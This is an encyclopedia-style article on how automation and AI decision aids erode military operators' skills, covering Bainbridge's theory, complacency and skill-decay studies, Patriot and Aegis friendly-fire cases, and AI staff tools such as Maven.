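# Skill Loss Among Military Operators Who Work With Automation and AI

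## How automation erodes an operator's skills: theory and experiments, 1983 to 2014

Armed forces use automated systems to track aircraft, sort sensor data and recommend targets, and they usually leave a person responsible for the result. That person has to notice when the system is wrong, overrule it, and carry on without it if it stops. Skill loss among military operators means losing the abilities those duties require, or never developing them. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in process plants and airline cockpits, and much of the basic theory comes from that work.

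In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave operators struggling when they have to take over. For example, an operator at a chemical plant may watch an automatic controller hold the process steady for months, then have to switch to manual when the controller starts to fail. The operator's first correction is too large, so the output overshoots, and the next correction sends it too far the other way. By then the operator cannot tell whether the plant or the corrections are at fault.

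The night-shift operator was exercising supervisory control, in which a machine runs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defense, sorted the problems of supervisory control into two groups, skill decay and loss of situational awareness. Situational awareness is a grasp of what is going on and what will probably happen next. The primer's military case was the Patriot missile system, whose crews had become supervisors of an automated weapon.

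A decision aid is software that sorts information, identifies objects or recommends actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Human-machine teaming is the general term for dividing a military task between people and automated or AI systems. The engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked such divisions on a ten-level scale, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level five, the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time.

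Skill atrophy is the decline of a person's skill through lack of practice. Deskilling is the loss of skill from a job or workforce. It can result from atrophy, reduced training or newcomers never learning the skill, so a unit can lose a skill even if none of its members has forgotten it.

Other terms describe mistakes in using the system. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when it is correct. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it are slow to detect failures and take over. All of these are relevant to meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have real, informed influence over the use of force,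 which means more than formal approval.

Skills are especially hard to maintain in the armed forces. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real during their careers.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge started from the designer's view that human operators are unreliable and should be removed from the system. Designers cannot work out how to automate everything, so operators keep the remaining tasks. Usually these are monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced. She argued that working this way erodes the abilities that both tasks require.

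Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how far to move a control and when. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators moving a plant's output from one steady level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing around the target. An experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring an automated process may perform like a novice. They then wait for the result of each action instead of acting ahead of it, and have to correct each clumsy action with another, which adds to their workload. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, the opposite of what they have.

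Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of the process, and people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. Bainbridge asked readers to think of a school subject they had passed an exam in and not thought about since. Operators also acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of 1983 and "riding on their skills", which their successors would therefore have had no chance to acquire. Bainbridge reported this as a concern in the field and offered no data on it.

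Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who is monitoring an automated system and must act at once does not have that time, and so acts on minimum information. This is the mechanism behind the out-of-the-loop problem, and it already had some experimental support. Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that Wickens and Kessel had found that people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

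Bainbridge thought that a less skilled person could not simply watch an automated system and call for help. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that when a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for judging even that.

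Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may require the greatest investment in operator training. Frequent alarms at least give operators plenty of experience of controlling the plant and thinking about it, but operators of a reliable system rarely have to intervene and so get almost none.

A hypothetical operator identifies 200 radar contacts a month by hand. The unit then installs a decision aid that identifies 198 of them correctly, and the operator handles only the 2 it gets wrong. The operator now gets a hundredth of the former practice, so what was one month's practice now takes more than eight years. An aid that made only 1 error in 200 would halve the remaining practice. The example also simplifies the operator's task by assuming that the operator knows which 2 contacts are wrong. In reality, the operator would have to check all 200 to find them, which would preserve the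 skill but cancel most of the labour saved.

Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge by late 2016 and judged the problems still unresolved. But Bainbridge had based her argument on scattered findings, and she did not establish how quickly each kind of skill loss sets in or which abilities decline first.

### Monitoring under constant and variable reliability

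Operators' attention to automation can lapse within minutes. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants working with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those working with alternating reliability.

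*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same research group, describes the experiment with 24 adults in detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and 9 (56.25%) at low reliability. After the fourth block, participants who faced changing reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while the constant-reliability group kept catching few of them. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

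Whether the constant level of reliability was high or low made no significant difference. People watched too little even when the routine missed 7 faults in 16, as long as the rate was steady. The researchers proposed that when a machine behaves steadily, people settle early on a view of it and stop revising it. However, the 1993 participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise links complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

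These experiments did not measure skill loss. The constant-reliability group in the 1992 report lost attention, but both groups had detected faults well under manual control, and two hours is hardly long enough to forget how. In a companion experiment in that report, people who alternated between ten-minute blocks of automated and manual work showed no lasting decline in performance when they returned to manual. The setting was also artificial, since volunteers worked at a desktop computer with an automated routine far less reliable than most organisations would accept in service.

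### How fast an unused skill fades

Losing the skill itself takes longer, and the evidence comes mostly from people who stopped practising altogether. Arthur and colleagues (1998) statistically combined 189 data points from 53 articles in a meta-analysis. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found practically no loss after less than a day without practice (0.01 standard deviations), but a loss of 1.40 standard deviations after a year or more. If scores follow a normal curve, the larger loss would take an average performer down to about the 8th percentile of the original group.

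Performance declined about three times as much on tasks scored for accuracy as on tasks scored for speed (1.02 standard deviations against 0.33). The decline was nearly the same on artificial laboratory tasks and realistic ones (0.98 against 0.93). Tatel warns against reading too much into the gap between accuracy and speed, because people trade one for the other. Someone who slows down to avoid mistakes will seem to have lost speed and kept accuracy. The figure for a year or more is also uncertain, since only 2% of the data points covered intervals that long and about half covered a week or less.

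Later meta-analyses also found that skills decline without use, but their estimates of the loss differed from earlier ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of skills with a physical component, combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It found that half the gains from training were lost after about 6.5 months without use when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear link with the length of disuse, although its data stopped at 180 days. A commander could not use any of these averages to set a refresher schedule for a particular weapon.

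Skill atrophy is at least partly reversible. Tatel describes an early experimenter, Swift, who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained over 11 days. In early case studies like this one, people relearned a skill faster than they had first learned it. Generational deskilling, in which newcomers never acquire the skill, may be harder to repair than disuse because the newcomers have nothing to relearn. However, Tatel also cites military research on tank gunnery and missile-launching tasks in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore lost skills.

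### Airline pilots: hands and heads

Operators of automated systems seldom stop work completely. They keep flying or standing watch while the machine does part of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how this affects experienced pilots. They based their predictions on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which trained pilots in instrument flying and retested them after four months without it. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

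Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with three levels of automation. In the first, the autopilot flew. In the second, the pilots steered by hand, following a flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make, while an automatic throttle managed speed. In the third, they had neither autopilot nor flight director. Only 2 of the 16 said they practised flying this way even sometimes.

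The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrivals they missed 8% of speed assignments with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in the missed approach, where pilots strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle, against 2 of 32 without the flight director. They therefore held speed less well there with partial automation than when flying entirely by hand. The researchers suspected that the errors on arrivals came from the automatic throttle itself, or from the pilots' understanding of it when the autopilot was off.

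Casner and colleagues saw more frequent and more serious problems in the thinking tasks, navigation and fault recognition taken together, than in hand-flying. To test fault recognition, they disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and planted three faults for the pilots to find. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Without the flight management computer, which normally handles navigation, 15 of the 16 could still tune a beacon and 15 could reach it. But in 5 of 32 altitude assignments the pilots were off by more than 300 feet, and those errors averaged 4,686 feet, compared with an average of 732 feet for the altitude errors in bare hand-flying on the arrivals.

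About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time under full automation and 6.9% of the time when flying entirely by hand. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered when automation was on. A plausible explanation is that pilots keep practising only if they follow the computer's work, for example by checking its course against a chart or its descent point against a rough calculation.

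This finding is a correlation in 16 volunteers, with no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. All 16 had first learned to fly by hand, so the results cannot show what happens to people who never did. The difference between manual and cognitive skills is still important for the military, because deciding whether a radar contact is hostile is much closer to navigation and fault-finding, the abilities that faded, than to holding an airspeed.

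### How the three failures feed one another

Complacency, automation bias and skill atrophy can all lead to an error that nobody catches. Switching off the aid helps to tell them apart. A complacent operator has stopped checking the aid but can still do the task by hand, as the 1992 participants could. An operator whose skill has atrophied cannot do the task by hand, even when paying attention. Automation bias occurs in the decision itself, and even a fully competent operator can show it by taking the machine's answer over the evidence on the screen.

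Complacency, skill loss and uncritical acceptance of advice can each bring on the others. Operators who stop checking also stop rehearsing, so months of complacency become disuse, as the mind-wandering result suggests. Operators who have lost the skill cannot work out their own answer to compare with the machine's, which makes wrong advice harder to reject. It also makes correct advice harder to recognise, which could feed algorithm aversion. Operators who accept advice without working the problem get no practice from it. Bainbridge had noticed that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". No single experiment during this period tested the whole cycle. Each link has some support, though its strength varies, and later studies of people working with AI aids have re-examined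 some of them.

### Remedies and their limits

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge preferred to let them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where this was not possible, as she expected would often happen, they needed simulators. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need frequent practice on a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to focus on general problem-solving strategies. She did not want operators to rely on written procedures for unfamiliar events, because procedures cannot cover every case. She also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then expect them to supply intelligence to the system.

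Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly returning an automated task to manual control improves later monitoring. Participants monitored an automated engine-status task over three 30-minute sessions while performing a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task manually for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so, and control groups never did. All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. When the engine task was automated again, both groups that had performed it manually detected significantly more failures.

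The result is encouraging, and the method is easy to copy. However, the experiment measured attention within an hour and a half, so it could not show whether ten minutes of manual work per shift would preserve a difficult skill for years. Automation in a plant or cockpit can also return a task to the operator at a quiet moment, but an air-defense crew cannot count on having real hostile aircraft to practise on. This pushes armed forces towards simulators, which don't prepare crews for situations nobody foresaw.

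Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to the habit of turning to training and procedures as remedies. They argue that both treat the person as a component to adjust until it fits the machine, much as Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend, stretched his guests or cut them down to fit an iron bed. Training "shortens" people when it confines them to the specified task, and "lengthens" them when it drills them to cope with an unintuitive design. Procedures are based on "work as imagined", meaning what planners suppose the job to be, which always differs from "work as done". In non-standard situations, departing from the rules can be safer than following them. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems keep running because of the variability in human performance that training and procedures aim to remove.

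This argument is conceptual and rests more on cases than on measurement, and it does not show that practice is useless. Its main example arguably points the other way. Boeing insisted that pilots moving to the 737 MAX from earlier models needed no extra training. Hollnagel and Dekker link that insistence directly to the two fatal crashes, and they object that the company denied pilots the chance to stretch their abilities. The criticism does hold against training used to make up for a design that hides what the automation is doing. The MAX pilots could not have practised responding to the software that pushed the nose down, because nobody had told them it existed.

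## Patriot missile crews and the shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 1984 to 2026

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004, the Army asked his team to explain why Patriot operators had shot down friendly aircraft. The team attributed the shootdowns more to skills the Army had never taught than to skills the operators had forgotten.

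### What the Army believed about automatic fire

Patriot's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object as, for instance, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. These modes are roughly levels five and six on Sheridan's scale.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traced the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing, with few points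 where an operator could influence an engagement.

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode, although some in the Army had wanted that to be the preferred way of operating. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that the firing logic was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

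The Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement, so operators switched to automatic. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but they shot none down. Hawley's (2007) review of the system's human factors, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army then staffed Patriot crews with less experienced people and gave them less training.

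Hawley had argued against this course in 1992, while working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defense. The people who developed the system and its training were not persuaded, so Hawley made the case in an unpublished paper, which later became the 2005 primer *The Human Side of Automation*. Hawley recalls that after the shootdowns, a warrant officer on the investigating team said the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The primer was published two years after the shootdowns. Hawley also said that specialists can foresee the kinds of error that automation will bring, but not their timing or number.

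### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system's computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense, and they fired, killing both airmen. Hawley's 2007 review puts the crew's decision time at under 10 seconds, while the British inquiry, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes in *Machine Failing*, put it at about a minute. Operational tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for such missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in operator training.

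Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They kept Patriot units in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that the system could select a target but not fire at it. Hawley reconstructed what happened next:

1. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only that the batteries should prepare to fire.
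3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so standby was all that held their fire. Once the launchers came off standby, the first one available launched.
4. The missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected target. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was an F/A-18, and the missile destroyed it.

The tactical director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The laboratory's earlier reports had instead described the error as a misclassification of the F/A-18 itself.

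These were 2 of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war, or 18%. The other nine were successful, all against ballistic missiles. The percentage covers only launches, so it doesn't show how many friendly aircraft the crews correctly left alone. Ding adds a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery, injuring nobody. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defense.

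### What the crews had not learned

Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team how to keep operators alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. The team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. It concluded that the designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. Bainbridge had made the same complaint about process plants. The crews accepted the computer's classifications uncritically, an example of automation bias.

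*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over high-level judgement and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Trainers taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, as a fixed sequence of tasks, even though each step in a battle depends on how the operator interprets the situation. A trainee could pass every task without understanding the battle as a whole. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at the battery's control station and the battalion's coordination centre.

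Hawley and colleagues based their estimates of how much practice crews needed on general research on expertise, not on data from Patriot crews. One estimate was that turning a novice into an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Another was 10,000 hours. The hours also had to include close coaching. Much of the unit training the team saw was closer to free play, in which crews ran through scenarios without an expert to explain why a decision was good or bad.

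This diagnosis rests largely on expert judgement. The team did not measure the skills of the crews who had fired or compare them with better-trained crews, and the full inquiry reports are classified. The best evidence for the diagnosis is that similar failures happened again. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes a unit that spent 2005 and 2006 preparing to test new Patriot software. Its crews completed the training events but did not meet the performance objectives. Hawley's 2007 review reports that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

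### What changed and what did not

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators how to query a classification. It also gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Under Weapon Safe, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so they no longer need to keep launchers on standby to prevent an unintended launch. This addressed the problem the tactical director had faced.

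Teaching methods changed much less. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using expert instructors and closely coached practice. The demonstration went well, and units gained access to extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, reported that Patriot required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Developing that expertise takes several years, and the Army's personnel system kept moving people to other jobs.

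Six years later, in the CNAS report, Hawley found many of the same problems. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and most of its changes were additions to old courses. Crews still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in software tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". This can be true even in semi-automatic mode, because requiring an operator's consent prevents a wrongful launch only if the operator can tell when to refuse. Operators who cannot judge the computer's classifications, and have been trained to trust them, will approve whatever it proposes, so the result is the same as if nobody were at the console. An unskilled crew that distrusted the computer would make a different mistake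 and hold fire against real missiles.

Hawley presented better training as only a partial answer. People are so bad at monitoring for long periods that Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this work. Hawley also wanted to keep automatic fire, because a mass ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot.

### A trainer for judgement

The Army later tried to teach some of the missing judgement by computer. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings built five training modules, which they describe in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017). Soldiers study simplified radar pictures, decide what to do and pick the factors behind their decision. The program then compares their answers with the consensus of experienced Patriot operators. Later modules present more threats at once and give less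 feedback.

Twenty soldiers tried it at Fort Bragg, taking a little over two hours on average. Eleven had been in their current assignment for six months or less. None was a commissioned officer, although the officer in the control station usually decides whether to fire. Average scores fell from 76% in the beginner module to 64% in the intermediate module, and ranged from 42% to 53% in the three advanced modules. Most participants held the certification required for real missions, so the low advanced scores suggest that certified operators often disagreed with the experts about difficult cases. Some of the disagreement may have been legitimate, because units follow different local procedures and the problems had no single correct answer.

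The soldiers rated their own skills in 11 areas before and after the course, and reported statistically significant gains in six, mostly to do with setting priorities and anticipating events. Their average rating for countering misclassified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, rose from 3.72 to 4.33 on a scale that ran up to 7, which the researchers did not count as significant. Soldiers found the trainer useful and hard, but the study had no comparison group and did not test later performance, so it does not show whether the trainer would improve their firing decisions.

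### Lost skills, missing skills or bad software?

Skill atrophy explains only part of the Patriot case. Hawley warned that operators may lose proficiency as they get less hands-on work, but most of the evidence concerns crews who had never learned the skill. The Army cut training after 1991, put novices in key posts and left known faults out of its training. The investigators had no measurements of the same operators over time, so they could not tell how much atrophy contributed. Crews who never learned to question a classification need full instruction rather than a refresher, and then enough time in the job to get good at it.

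Ding traces the cause further back, to how the US military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Patriot's crews were given a system that was poor at telling friend from foe. The weakness had already shown up in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding's other example is a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software had grown as the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

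Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have substantially reduced the risk in 2003, because they had very little time or information with which to overrule the computer. This argument is persuasive for the Tornado, especially if the crew had only ten seconds, but weaker for the F/A-18. In that case, the tactical director needed to know only that "ready" meant "fire" while the batteries were in automatic mode, and did not need to judge better than the computer what was in the sky. Training could have taught this, although a better design would have made that training unnecessary.

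The two explanations overlap more than Ding suggests. Ding draws on an interview with Hawley, who in his own reports blames decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Poor training left the crews less able to do a job that poor software had made harder.

### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The crew seem to have misread or misunderstood the data rather than considered and rejected them, so this was not clearly a case of algorithm aversion. Their error also differed from that of the Patriot crews, who trusted a system that was wrong.

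Official investigators mainly blamed human error, including stress. Ding again points to the system's design. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding an indicator. In one reconstruction, Aegis also gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate figures for the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

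Skill was also a factor. The officer directing the ship's weapons was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and used the screen to hold sticky notes. Hawley and Mares recount that, after more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that marginally skilled operators cannot build situational awareness however sophisticated their equipment is, and that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals.

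### Air-defense shootdowns since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also equipped with Aegis, fired on two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea. Its crew lacked team training, among other things, and mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. They hit that jet, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missed the second. The investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos: how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025), described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

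The investigators cited "deficient unit and force watchstander proficiency" (watchstanders are the sailors on duty), in passages quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for its carrier strike group but had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The captain had lost situational awareness, and the team in the combat information center could not help restore it. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough.

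The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft was also not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. Navy officials told TWZ and other reporters that the identification problem affected other ships too, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. The investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given the information available. Their findings support both Hawley's concern about expertise and Ding's concern about software. However, the Navy attributed the crew's weakness to too little practice with the strike group, so the Gettysburg case is better evidence of inadequate training than of skill loss caused by automation.

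Two friendly-fire losses in 2026 are harder to use as evidence of skill loss among air-defense crews. On 4 December, an American fighter shot down a US Air Force F-16 near Iran, as Gordon (2026) reported in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*. The military blamed "incorrect targeting", according to Phillips (2026) in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, but an aircrew made the mistake, not an air-defense crew. Earlier in the year, a US fighter pilot had to eject in a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident, which came to wider notice through CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. That case will be evidence about operator skill only if investigators report how well the people who fired knew their system.

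## AI decision aids and military judgement, 2017 to 2026

Patriot and Aegis crews had to identify objects in the sky, often within a minute. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven, its first flagship AI programme, and AI aids have since spread from weapon consoles to the staffs that study intelligence, choose targets and write plans. There, an aid selects reports, combines them and drafts options, and seldom gives a single answer to accept or refuse. It has therefore influenced a decision well before anyone approves it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". A Patriot operator who doubted a classification could check the track on the screen, but a planner choosing among three drafted options may have no sign that a fourth was possible.

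### Maven and the shrinking staff

The Maven Smart System uses computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help staffs identify targets. According to The Nation (2026), the Pentagon moved oversight of Project Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2022, which allowed the software company Palantir to add detailed maps.

Using Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take this comparison from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They also cite press reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that used to take hours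 or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

The comparison does not show how many of the 2,000 people identified targets and how many did support work. Even so, a cell of 20 can train far fewer people. If everyone served for two years, the old cell would give 1,000 new people a year some experience of targeting, while the new one would give it to 10, who would mostly learn to work with Maven. The first 20 could be people who had learned targeting by hand, so the loss of skill might not show at first but would appear when they left, as in Bainbridge's process plants.

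Planning staffs may shrink too. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. People still select the targets. In August, the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT to its general AI platform for planning and logistics work. Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *The Machine Staff* that tools like these should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely spare the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals that an enemy could detect. It also has fewer spare people if the network fails or a section chief is lost in a crisis, so they want the Pentagon to test the idea in one headquarters first.

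They expect the largest cuts in intelligence synthesis and in "running estimates", the assessments that each staff section keeps up to date for the commander. The smaller staff would have more expertise per officer. But officers presumably acquire some of that expertise by maintaining estimates by hand, so a headquarters that automates this work will need another way to develop it.

### Warnings from officers and educators

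Probasco, whose earlier study documented what Maven could save, later wrote about the possible drawbacks of military AI. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) introduces her August essay in Foreign Affairs, which examines how growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. The Pentagon has decided to make Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a lasting place in military plans and budgets.

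Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on transformation, has said that people who use AI more use their brains differently. He wants officers "to be able to critique what we see from AI", according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its users mentally sharp or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason.

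In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn military academies that commanders who habitually defer to software get less practice at what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Commanders develop this ability by making their own judgements under uncertainty. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also fear that staffs using the same few models will all miss the same things. Research described by Defense One offers some support for this, including an Air Force Research Laboratory paper which found that language models can make their users' thinking more alike. Morteza Dehghani, who helped write the paper, warned that experienced analysts may stop following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions.

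These are arguments about what should happen if practice disappears, and their premises fit the older research on automation. They do not measure how much judgement any officer has lost. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a concern that would apply even to fully skilled officers. They said that human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

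### Experienced doctors with and without AI

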